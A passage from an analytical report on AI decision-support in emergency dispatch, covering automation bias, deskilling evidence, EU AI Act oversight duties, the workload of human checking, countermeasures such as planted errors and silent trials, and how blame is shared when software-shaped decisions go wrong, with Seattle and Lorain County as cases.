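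Her experience would also make the copilot look better than it is. If she noticed only 30% of its errors, that would be about one every eight shifts, and she might estimate the error rate at 0.3% instead of 1%. She learns nothing from the mistakes she misses unless someone tells her later. A more accurate copilot makes this worse, because at an error rate of 0.1% she would notice a wrong suggestion only about once in 80 shifts.

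Even a short run of good advice can make people less vigilant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

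| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct answer. A centre that judged its staff by overall accuracy with a reliable copilot would barely see this difference. It might then put its newest officers on the copilot desk, even though they would be the least able to catch an error. The experiment can't show how large the gap would be in a dispatch room, where copilots should be wrong less often and experienced officers rely on different skills.

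The order in which an officer sees information also matters. If she sees the copilot's label "minor fall" before forming her own view, she may ask the caller how far the man fell and whether he can stand, but never ask what landed on him. The label then affects which evidence she collects as well as how she interprets it, so her notes agree with the label when she checks it against them. The research that Hou and colleagues cite suggests that this is more likely when she has had little time with the case before seeing the label.

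Fear of blame can lead an officer to follow advice she believes is wrong. If she accepts a bad recommendation, she can point out that the system made it, but if she overrides a good one, she has to defend the decision alone. Suppose she expects twice as much blame for a wrong override as for wrongly following the copilot. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the copilot is wrong, her expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following it. She can therefore expect less blame for following the copilot, although overriding it is more likely to be right for the patient. Overriding carries less expected blame only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the copilot is wrong.

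These numbers are invented. Blame can also work in the opposite direction. A centre that disciplines officers for sending too many ambulances gives them a reason to ignore a copilot that recommends sending more. An officer's response depends on which mistake she expects to have to explain, and she will probably learn that from how managers treated the last colleague who made one.

### Why officers ignore alerts that are right

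Repeated false alerts make officers distrust the system. Some guidance on AI treats this distrust as a bias of its own. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, lists it separately from over-reliance on automation.

An officer may dismiss alerts for reasons other than carelessness. Most of the alerts may be false, as in Copenhagen. Each one also interrupts her while she is talking to someone, so dismissing it helps her immediately. If she dismisses a correct alert, she may never learn what happened to the patient after the ambulance took over.

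False alerts therefore lower a, the first of the two terms that the officer controls. Suppose a copilot is still right in 90% of cases, but its interruptions have annoyed officers so much that they decide correctly in only 84% of those cases. Even if distrust makes them much better at resisting wrong advice, raising r from 0.30 to 0.80, their combined accuracy falls to 83.6% (0.756 + 0.080). This is slightly worse than they would do without a copilot, perhaps because the interruptions distract them.

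The effect could spread to more accurate alerts. A dispatcher who is used to closing cardiac arrest warnings may also close a warning about a wrong address if it appears in the same box, even if address warnings are nearly always right. None of the experiments with doctors or students tested this, but a centre could check its logs to see whether officers became quicker to dismiss one type of alert after a run of false alarms from another.

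The same officer can rely on a copilot too much and too little in one shift. She might dismiss a correct cardiac arrest alert at 2 am and accept a wrong ambulance recommendation five minutes later. Her general level of trust can't easily explain both mistakes. In each case she does what takes the least effort: she closes a box that interrupts her, and she accepts an option that is already on the screen. Skitka and her colleagues, quoted in Aviation Today, explained automation bias the same way: "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort". So telling officers to trust the copilot more, or less, would fix one mistake at the risk of making the other more common.

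### Whether officers lose skill

An officer can catch a wrong recommendation only if she could have made a good decision without it. If regular use of a copilot erodes her skill, r will fall over time, and so will her performance whenever the copilot is unavailable.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several centres introduced it, to see how doctors who regularly used AI performed when it was off. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

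That would be a serious loss of skill if AI caused it, but the study was observational. It compared two periods, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between them, such as different patients or heavier workloads. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost the ability to find growths or were just less attentive when nothing highlighted the growths. Reduced attention would be easier to reverse.

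A later prospective trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The inexperienced doctors' polyp detection rate was 31.9% before they used AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was turned off. The rates before and after AI were not significantly different, so the trial found neither a clear loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

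The experienced doctors did not perform significantly better even with AI switched on. They may have relied on it too little to lose any skill, so their results offer limited reassurance about people who depend on a system every day. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another colonoscopy study as evidence that doctors learn from AI over time. The evidence is mixed, and one alarming result does not establish that AI makes professionals worse.

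Staff who use a copilot may lose some dispatch skills more easily than others. A call-taker keeps practising listening because she still has to listen to every caller. But if the copilot always fills in the address, she may lose the habit of asking for a cross street, and if it always ranks the ambulances, a dispatcher may forget which routes flood or which hospital entrance is closed at night. A centre could measure this by comparing decisions made before the copilot was introduced with decisions made on later shifts without it, preferably choosing the shifts at random so that quiet nights don't distort the result.

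### The failed alert system in Lorain County

During an outage, officers need those skills immediately and also need to stop using the system. In Lorain County, Ohio, the family of police lieutenant Aaron Bober alleges that dispatchers kept using an automated alert system (apparently not AI) after it had failed, instead of using the manual backup.

Bober collapsed at home on 21 November 2025. His wife, a nurse, called 911 and gave him chest compressions. More than nine minutes into the call, nobody had arrived. According to the suit, dispatchers had not told the agencies relying on the alert system that it was down.

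The centre's director wrote in a letter to the local fire chief that the dispatchers had known about the failure for nearly 90 minutes before Bober's call, News 5 Cleveland reports. According to the family's lawyer, Brian Balser, when the fire captain phoned, the dispatcher confirmed that the system was down and mentioned informing the supervisor.

If the account is right, automation bias does not fully explain this, because the dispatchers knew the system was faulty. They may have expected it to recover at any moment, or assumed that switching to the backup was the supervisor's decision. Either would be easy to understand in the first few minutes of an outage, but much harder after an hour.

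The fire department reported that it took about 4 minutes 32 seconds to respond that day, compared with its average of 1 minute 18 seconds. That was presumably only part of the wait, since Bober's wife had been on the phone for more than twice as long. Balser says medical experts reviewed the records and concluded that Bober would have survived without the delay. The lawyer for the county and its 911 centre declined to comment.

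## Whether human oversight can work in the time available

An officer may have a minute or two to spot one wrong AI suggestion among many right ones. The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch such errors. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it sets no minimum time for a check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Point 5(d) of Annex III to the AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or prioritises calls for these services. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the wording. Under point 2, AI is also high-risk if it is used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

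The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, clarifies which tools count as high-risk. They include software that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker judge severity, even though the call-taker still makes the decision. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert closely fits that description. Sweden's ranking of waiting patients would presumably qualify too, since it sets priorities for dispatch.

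A tool that transcribes calls and picks out keywords falls outside point 5(d), because the Commission considers that it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. A product that highlights the word "unconscious" could fall inside or outside point 5(d), depending on what the supplier says the product is for. Either way, the software can mislead the officer if it transcribes the caller's words incorrectly.

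Forecasting tools are just as hard to classify. A model that predicts where a wildfire could spread is not high-risk under point 5(d), but one that also recommends where to send crews is. The European Commission exempts a tool that interprets fire or flood risk to help position crews in advance, if analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about shutdowns. It does not treat software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage as high-risk, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage by itself. However, an operator who believes a false warning could switch loads unnecessarily, and one who relies on the warnings could miss an outage that the software did not predict. It is unclear whether a European version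 of PG&E's shutoff models would count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arendt, the Commission consulted on draft guidelines for these classifications until 23 July 2026, so the final wording may differ.

Once a system counts as high-risk, its provider, usually the company that develops it, has duties under Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

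- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output in any particular situation;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Halting an AI system is difficult in dispatch because someone must still rank the waiting patients after a supervisor switches off the automated ranking. The halt is safe only if her staff can rank patients by hand.

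The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the deployer, in this case the command centre. The centre must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though the article doesn't mention automation bias. The centre must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

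All of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force and moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The official reason, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, was that the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a separate date of August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The Act originally set that later date for systems already on the market, so a copilot that a public dispatch centre already uses may have almost three years longer to comply than a new one.

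A weaker duty already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support "AI literacy", meaning that their staff understand the AI they work with. Until July 2026, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

### Who has to prevent automation bias, and how anyone would prove a breach

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name one. Article 14 puts the duty to enable awareness of the bias on the provider alone, and they argue that this doesn't match the causes. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, including how many dispatchers are on each shift.

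Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as imposing the same duty, because staff who don't know about the bias arguably lack the necessary training. That reading would make command centres partly responsible, though a court might not accept it.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as only requiring them to tell people that the bias exists. They would rather read it as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. The experiments support them. Even after 20 hours of training in AI, the doctors in Pakistan did much worse when the advice contained errors, and a sentence in a manual is unlikely to help more than that training did.

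Proving a breach would be difficult. Suppose a dispatcher accepts the copilot's label "minor fall" and the rider dies. She might have made the same mistake without the copilot, as the doctors in Madrid often did. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a single decision will rarely be enough to show bias, and that re-creating the conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the staff knew about the bias and whether time stamps suggest inattention.

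Human oversight is also difficult because someone has to know what the right decision was. One example is a recruitment tool whose provider treats it as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test, but the person overseeing the tool may still judge the process fair. Dispatch has similar disputes, such as whether a patient in severe pain with normal vital signs should go first.

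Still, a dispatch centre could collect better evidence than most employers, because many of its cases have outcomes that someone can check. It could hide the copilot's advice on a random share of suitable decisions and later pick out those where the advice was wrong. Suppose officers made the wrong choice the copilot recommended in 60 of 100 such cases when they saw the advice, and in 35 of 100 when they didn't. Seeing the advice would then have raised the error rate by about 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 38. This wouldn't prove what happened in the rider's case, but it would show a regulator that the centre had a problem. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires a centre to run such a test.

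Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about under-reliance. Because the Act names only over-reliance, a provider might play safe by designing a system that encourages people to reject its output. They read the Act's focus on over-reliance as a preference for human autonomy, even if that means some human error. That preference is defensible in some settings, but in an ambulance queue patients bear the consequences of those errors. The Swedish nurses would have made more correct choices, as the trial measured them, if they had never overridden the ranking.

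The Act's exemptions create a further gap. A provider can decide for itself that its product poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares a human assessment, and no authority has to review that decision before the product goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on a system meant only to support them. The tool for positioning fire crews is exempt from the high-risk duties because a commander confirms its output, so Article 14 does not require its provider to help that commander guard against confirming it automatically.

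### When the promise of oversight excuses a faulty system

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it. For example, a centre buying a copilot might refuse software that gives wrong advice in 100 of every 1,000 decisions, then accept the same software because an officer will review each suggestion. If the officer catches only 30 of the 100 errors, as in the earlier invented example, the centre has accepted 70 that it believes it has prevented.

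Public promises of human oversight rarely include a figure for how many errors people will catch. Honolulu promises human review, and Geolava describes its forecasts as decision support, but neither statement includes such a figure.

There are still good reasons to keep an officer in charge. Without her, all 100 errors would get through instead of 70. She also knows things that the software doesn't, such as that one of the waiting patients is lying outdoors in the cold. Oversight can also mean withdrawing a tool, as the Welsh ambulance service did when it removed the call-takers' flags. But these reasons don't justify assuming that she will catch an error when nobody has measured how often she does. A centre should therefore judge a copilot by the results that officers achieve with it, including when it is wrong.

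Ramos, the Californian police chief, expects that dispatchers could become supervisors of AI, stepping in for complex or high-risk situations while software manages routine tasks. He recommends making this change in phases, with validation along the way. The phases are sensible, but the division of labour depends on someone being able to tell which calls are routine. The rider's call looks routine because the label is wrong, so a dispatcher who steps in only when a call looks serious would not intervene.

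### Forty-five minutes of every hour

Suppose a copilot makes 30 suggestions an hour at one desk, and the officer needs 90 seconds to check each one properly by replaying part of the call, reading the notes and looking at the map. Checking them all takes 45 minutes of every hour, which leaves the officer 15 minutes for the work the copilot is supposed to help with.

Even that understates the problem, because suggestions don't arrive at even intervals. If three come within a minute, the third has to wait while she checks the first two. When suggestions arrive at random and each check takes the same time t, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average delay before a decision:

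$$\text{delay} = t + \frac{\rho\, t}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Here ρ is the share of her time that checking takes up. The table assumes that she does nothing except check.

| Suggestions an hour | Time per check | Checking per hour | Average delay before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 seconds | 15 minutes | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 30 | 20 seconds | 10 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 30 | 90 seconds | 45 minutes | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
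| 38 | 90 seconds | 57 minutes | 15 minutes 45 seconds |

With eight more suggestions an hour, the average delay more than quadruples. At 40 an hour, checking would take up all her time and the backlog would keep growing. A storm could easily bring that many, so full checking would break down on the nights when a wrong ambulance decision is hardest to correct.

Some decisions can't wait for a 90-second check. The check would take longer than the American Heart Association's target time for recognising a cardiac arrest, and in Essen it would nearly double the average time to alert a unit after a road-accident call.

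A centre could hire people to do the checking. Keeping one desk staffed all year takes 8,760 hours. If an officer works about 1,700 hours a year, 45 minutes of checking per hour would require nearly four extra people for each desk. But Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, report staff shortages of more than 25% in many US centres, and up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction for each new call-taker. Training four people could therefore take up to 2,880 hours, during which the instructors are away from their own desks.

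Performance targets may also discourage checking. NENA's answering standard measures only how long callers wait, so a centre's figures get worse if checks make callers wait longer, but not if call-takers skip the checks.

The practical solution is to check fewer suggestions thoroughly and the rest briefly. Suppose three of the 30 could do serious harm if wrong, such as a recommendation to leave a district without an ambulance. Spending 90 seconds on each of those and ten seconds on each of the others would take nine minutes an hour. The centre should choose the three by the consequences of the action rather than by the copilot's confidence, which may be very high even when it has transcribed "horse" as "house".

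### When one-click approval is a check

An officer's approval is a check only if she would probably have refused a wrong proposal. If she approves 97% of correct proposals and 95% of wrong ones, her approval is almost no evidence that a proposal is right and only records her consent. If she approved 97% of correct proposals but only 30% of wrong ones, her approval would be useful evidence.

Human oversight is more likely to work under several conditions. The operator needs information that didn't come from the copilot, such as the caller's voice or a message from the crew. Refusing a suggestion has to be about as easy as accepting it, without a form to fill in while callers are waiting. The operator also needs the authority to refuse and enough time to find a reason to do so. A queue like Knogin's meets the first condition only if the operator opens the source records and they include something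 other than the copilot's own summary.

Time stamps offer limited help in telling considered approvals from automatic ones. A dispatcher who approves a proposal after two seconds may have listened to the whole call and already chosen the same ambulance. An approval after two minutes may mean only that she was busy with another caller. Clusters of approvals are more informative, because a dispatcher who approves twelve proposals in 30 seconds at the end of a shift can't have considered them all.

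EU data protection law may also treat a decision as automated even though a person clicked to approve it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, about credit scores, the European Court of Justice asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if a person had the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision could still count as automated when both provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. Dispatch differs greatly from consumer credit, so it is uncertain how a court would apply this reasoning to sending an ambulance. But a centre whose only evidence is the click would have a weak argument that a person made the decision.

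### What countermeasures cost and how well they work

Much of the evidence on reducing automation bias comes from outside dispatch, and most of the options require extra time or staff. The illustrative figures below assume a desk that receives 30 suggestions an hour, three of which could do serious harm.

| Countermeasure | Assumed use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | 10 seconds for each of the three gravest decisions | 30 seconds an hour |
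| Showing uncertainty | 2 seconds to read each rating | 1 minute an hour |
| Fewer alerts | 10 suggestions instead of 30, at 90 seconds each | Saves 30 minutes an hour, but loses some correct alerts |
| Second reader | 60 seconds for each of the three gravest decisions | 3 minutes an hour of a colleague's time, plus any wait for her |
| Planted errors | Two a month for each officer, at 90 seconds each | 36 minutes per officer a year, plus preparation |
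| Silent trial | Reviewers spend 5 minutes on each of 500 cases | About 42 hours of reviewers' time |
| Drills without the system | Two hours every three months | 8 hours per officer a year, which colleagues have to cover |

**Recording one's own judgement first** is meant to stop a copilot's label from shaping the questions an officer asks. She would choose an ambulance or a priority before seeing the copilot's choice. If the two differ, she knows that one of them needs a second look. The centre also gets a record of what she would have done alone, which an investigator would otherwise lack. The method suits rankings and recommendations better than alerts, because holding back a cardiac arrest warning until the dispatcher has typed her opinion would waste seconds that the patient needs. Neither of the two randomised dispatch trials tested the method, so the support for it comes mainly from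 the research on time pressure that Hou and colleagues cite.

**Showing uncertainty** is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Accuracy ratings helped doctors in one trial, while the Swedish confidence colours made little difference to dispatchers. Attaching an action to the rating might help. An orange mark could come with a question for the nurse, such as whether the patient's breathing has changed since the call, so that the officer can do something besides accept or refuse.

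The obvious remedy for alarm fatigue is to issue fewer alerts, usually by raising the software's alert threshold. Suppose a higher threshold had cut the sensitivity of Copenhagen's software from 85.0% to 77.5% and raised its specificity from 97.4% to 99.4%. False alerts would have fallen from 4,366 to about 1,008, but true alerts would also have fallen, from 944 to about 860. The 84 cardiac arrests no longer flagged might be the least obvious ones, which dispatchers are also most likely to miss. A centre should therefore count how many of these cases its staff would have recognised anyway.

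The AI Act requires a second reader in only one case. According to the European Commission, before a deployer acts on a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The Act has no such rule for dispatch. Adding a second reader may not reduce errors much, since Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as individuals, although the pairs shared the monitoring. The second check should be independent, so a supervisor should hear part of the call or read the original notes before she sees the AI summary or her colleague's opinion. At three grave decisions an hour, this is feasible if a colleague is free when the decision arises.

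Planting errors is the most direct way to find out how often officers catch wrong advice. The centre inserts a recommendation it knows is wrong, and the software blocks the order if the officer approves it. The experiments on students, doctors and radiologists used essentially the same method. That makes it a sound way to measure detection but doesn't show that it improves vigilance.

An officer tested twice a month would have 24 results after a year. If she caught 12 of the 24 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 30% and 70%, which is too uncertain a basis for disciplining her. Pooling the results of 65 officers, the number of dispatchers in Copenhagen, would shrink the margin to about 2.5 percentage points either way if the tests were independent. The results are therefore much better suited to judging the copilot and the working conditions than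 to judging individuals. During live tests, an officer dealing with a fake error may be slower to reach a real patient. Running most tests in a simulator would be safer, although officers may be more alert there than at 4 am on a real shift.

Before launch, a centre can run a silent trial, in which the software processes live calls but nobody sees its output. This takes none of the dispatchers' time and can reveal faults that don't show up in tests on old recordings, such as Copenhagen's undersized servers. The trial must run longer when the emergency is rare. At Copenhagen's rate of cardiac arrests, a centre would need about 15,000 calls to see 100 of them, or roughly six weeks at 130,000 calls a year. A silent trial measures how often the advice is right but not what dispatchers do with it, so the next phase should be a randomised trial like those in Copenhagen and Sweden.

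**Drills without the copilot** prepare officers for an outage and keep them able to judge its advice when it is working, but experienced staff to run them are hard to find. Nashville's emergency communications department has tried using AI for this kind of practice with new and existing staff. In the system that Chen and Ma describe, a language model simulates the caller over an ordinary telephone line, with a choice of ages, emotional states and levels of English. Over six months, 190 people used it for 1,120 sessions. It is separate from live operations and has no access to incoming emergency calls.

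The software also assesses each session against the department's protocols, which the researchers and staff turned into 1,651 formal rules. The language model answers only narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address within the first three turns, and the software combines the answers using ordinary logic. In a test on 1,244 real calls, this approach agreed with experts 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the best version that left the whole assessment to a language model. The test shows that software can mark a drill fairly reliably, but it didn't measure whether drills stop skills from fading.

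One trainee reported a system error, claiming to have verified the caller's address without receiving credit. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming the spelling or a cross street. Chen and Ma found that many error reports in training reflected stress rather than software faults. A centre that relies on officers to report a copilot's mistakes should therefore compare each report with the recording and check some calls with no reported errors. Staff currently review fewer than 10% of calls manually.

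## Who answers for a decision the software shaped

When a patient dies after a copilot's mistake, the dispatcher is the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the order. Others may have had a better chance to prevent the death, including people who were off duty when it happened.

In an invented case, an ambulance comes free at 2:10 am while two patients are waiting. One is a 58-year-old woman whose chest pain has eased. The other is a 71-year-old man with a fever and stomach pain. His daughter rang back at 1:58 to say that he was breathing fast and "talking rubbish", and a call-taker typed her words into his record.

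The copilot then raised the man's risk score from 46 to 60 out of 100, which still left him second to the woman, who had 63. The new score reflected his fast breathing but not his confusion, because the developer had trained the model on nurses' notes, and nurses don't describe confusion as "talking rubbish". With the confusion included, he would have scored 71 and ranked first. The copilot also raises an alert when a waiting patient's score rises by at least 20 points, but his had risen by only 14.

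The dispatcher approved the ambulance for the woman after nine seconds. The dispatcher was on the radio to another crew at the time and would have had to open the man's record to see what his daughter had said. The woman turned out to be stable, and the man died before the next ambulance reached him.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed | What they would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
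| Developer | The model did worse on notes that quoted callers; a technical appendix mentioned this | Train the model on callers' own words | Why the company sold it to a centre whose notes often quote callers |
| Buyer (the service's director) | The model's overall accuracy; she had not read the appendix | Run the full three-month silent trial instead of two weeks | Why she launched it without testing it on the centre's own notes |
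| Clinical lead who set the threshold | The original threshold of 10 points produced 60 alerts a night, most of them false | Check which true alerts a higher threshold would lose | Why he doubled it without checking |
| Supervisor | Two dispatchers were absent, and notes from repeat calls were piling up unread | Ask a nurse to read those notes | Why she told staff to clear the queue faster |
| Dispatcher | The ranking, and that patients can get worse while they wait | Open the man's record, which takes about 20 seconds | Why she approved the order without opening it |

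Several different choices might have saved him, so an inquiry could not settle who was responsible by identifying one. A better-trained model would have ranked him first, the old threshold would have triggered an alert, and the dispatcher could have read the note. The time each person had is a better guide to responsibility. The dispatcher had a few seconds for one decision, while the clinical lead had weeks of alerts to study before making a change that affected every patient on every shift.

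### Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps

This dispatcher could easily become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had given them confusing information about what was happening.

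Elish's account fits the invented case well. Most of the conditions that made the dispatcher's mistake likely were in place before her shift began. But being the last person involved does not clear her of blame. If the screen had shown the daughter's words beside the ranking, and the dispatcher had had a quiet minute to read them, she would deserve a much larger share of the blame. An inquiry therefore needs to establish how much control she had.

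In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite concern, that there may be nobody to blame. Traditionally, people are responsible for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. When a machine learns its behaviour from data, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and its users may be unable to control it. It then seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for the result.

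In the invented case, the developer knew that the model had trouble with quoted speech, although nobody at the company decided that "talking rubbish" should count for nothing and nobody could have predicted a score of exactly 60. A road engineer who leaves a junction dangerous is responsible for the crashes there even if she can't predict which driver will crash. The same reasoning applies to the developer, so the gap is much smaller than it first appears.

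Another difficulty is what philosophers call the problem of many hands. Five people each made a modest mistake with a partial excuse, and no one person's share of the blame seems to match the seriousness of a death. This problem arises because control is divided among many people, whereas Matthias was concerned with cases where nobody has enough control.

One reply to both Elish and Matthias is that an institution remains answerable for whatever it chooses to deploy. The ambulance service selected the copilot, set its threshold and decided how many dispatchers were on duty. It also knew that some rankings would be wrong. In the Swedish trial, the software's first choice was wrong in about 28% of comparisons, so a service that adopts a similar tool can't call a wrong ranking unforeseeable. The ambulance service can explain the death, compensate the family and change the system without first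 proving that any employee deserves punishment.

This is the most useful of the three approaches to the invented case, but the service could apologise, pay the family from public funds and still leave the threshold at 20. To prevent that, the service would have to name a person in advance for each important decision, such as the clinical lead for the threshold, and require that person to report on the decision's effects. Institutional accountability also shouldn't protect a reckless individual, such as a dispatcher who read the daughter's words and ignored them because she wanted to finish her coffee.

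A minor case at Seattle's police department shows how an inquiry into one person's conduct can lead to scrutiny of the institution's rules. A complaint in 2024 accused a sergeant of using tools like ChatGPT to help write emails and internal reports. The Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025), the city's police watchdog, noted that the department's computer policy gave no guidance on whether or how employees could use AI. The office cleared the sergeant and urged the department to write a clear policy, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025).

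### Seattle's AI on medical calls

Seattle's fire department faces a larger dispute over software from Corti, the Danish company behind the cardiac arrest alert that Copenhagen tested. The software has sent dispatchers live prompts since December 2023, according to the Seattle Times investigation *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). It listens to every 911 medical call. If it classifies a call as suitable for a nurse line in Texas, it suggests that the dispatcher transfer the caller there instead of sending an ambulance immediately.

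American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. When the department started using the line in 2022, it exempted ambulances the nurses ordered from the city's time standards and stopped tracking how long they took. That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for one. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate.

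The live prompts had not started when Hogan called, so they played no part in her death. But the same exemption applies to callers whom dispatchers now transfer after a prompt. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told a council committee in September 2026 that tracking such calls is up to AMR because they "are now out of our system" (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). A wrong prompt would probably do harm by making someone wait too long, and the city doesn't measure those waits. This is a kind of responsibility gap created by a contract rather than by an unpredictable machine. Some other cities track these ambulances and set time limits for them. Seattle could ask AMR for the same terms, but the company signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change.

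The public evidence on whether the prompts help is thin. In a 2024 Corti press release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited them with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line. The department later corrected this to 32%. Sayre had hoped dispatchers would start transferring callers at more similar rates, but they didn't. The increase suggests the prompts influenced dispatchers, much as the ranking did in Sweden. It doesn't show that the additional transfers were right, though Corti says those transfers followed the department's protocols. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that the system had been "validated" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. A year later the department had no figures to publish on whether callers were better or worse off.

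In November 2026 Beekman reported that a technology officer in Seattle's city government had warned the fire department in 2019 about AI on medical calls. She knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias by race and gender, according to the Daily Chronicle's reprint of his article, *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions and recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo also covered bias by accent and disability.

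Her warning is more plausible because the prompts depend on the caller's words, pace and tone, as Scoggins told the committee. Someone who speaks slowly after a stroke, or whose accent the software transcribes badly, might therefore get a different result from a fluent speaker with the same symptoms. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, co-written by the computational linguist Emily Bender, similarly argues about Seattle that a service can't be sure speech software will work for all its callers unless it tests the software on the full range of them.

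The department could run such a test on recorded calls. If the software wrongly suggested the nurse line for 2% of seriously ill callers in one group and 4% in another, reviewers would need about 1,100 calls from seriously ill people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Seattle received nearly 198,000 emergency calls in 2025, so this should be possible for the larger groups. For a small language community, the test might need several years of calls, or recordings shared between cities.

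Experts have called on the department to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation is complete. City officials reply that human dispatchers make the final decisions and are trained to treat callers fairly, according to *AI now used on all Seattle 911 medical calls, experts urge review*, NewsBreak's partly AI-written summary of the November report. The department and Corti had said much the same in June. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, added that dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

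That reply is reasonable for an obvious mistake, such as a prompt to transfer a caller who can't breathe. It is much weaker for bias, because even a fair dispatcher handles one caller at a time and can't see that the software makes twice as many mistakes with one group as with another. Only someone who compares thousands of calls could see the pattern. The reply also puts the dispatcher in a moral crumple zone, because if she has "the ultimate authority", as Lombard put it, a wrong transfer will look like her mistake.

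The city would lose no publicly demonstrated benefit by suspending the prompts, though more ambulances might go to people with minor problems. It would learn more by hiding them on a random half of calls, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts. The University of Washington is already evaluating the system, though officials gave few details in September. Either way, the evaluators will need to know how long transferred patients waited, so the city or AMR has to supply those times.

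### Who had a duty to act on the memo

The technology officer identified the risk and proposed how to address it. The fire department received her warning, ran the project and decided when the prompts would go live, so it had the main duty to act.

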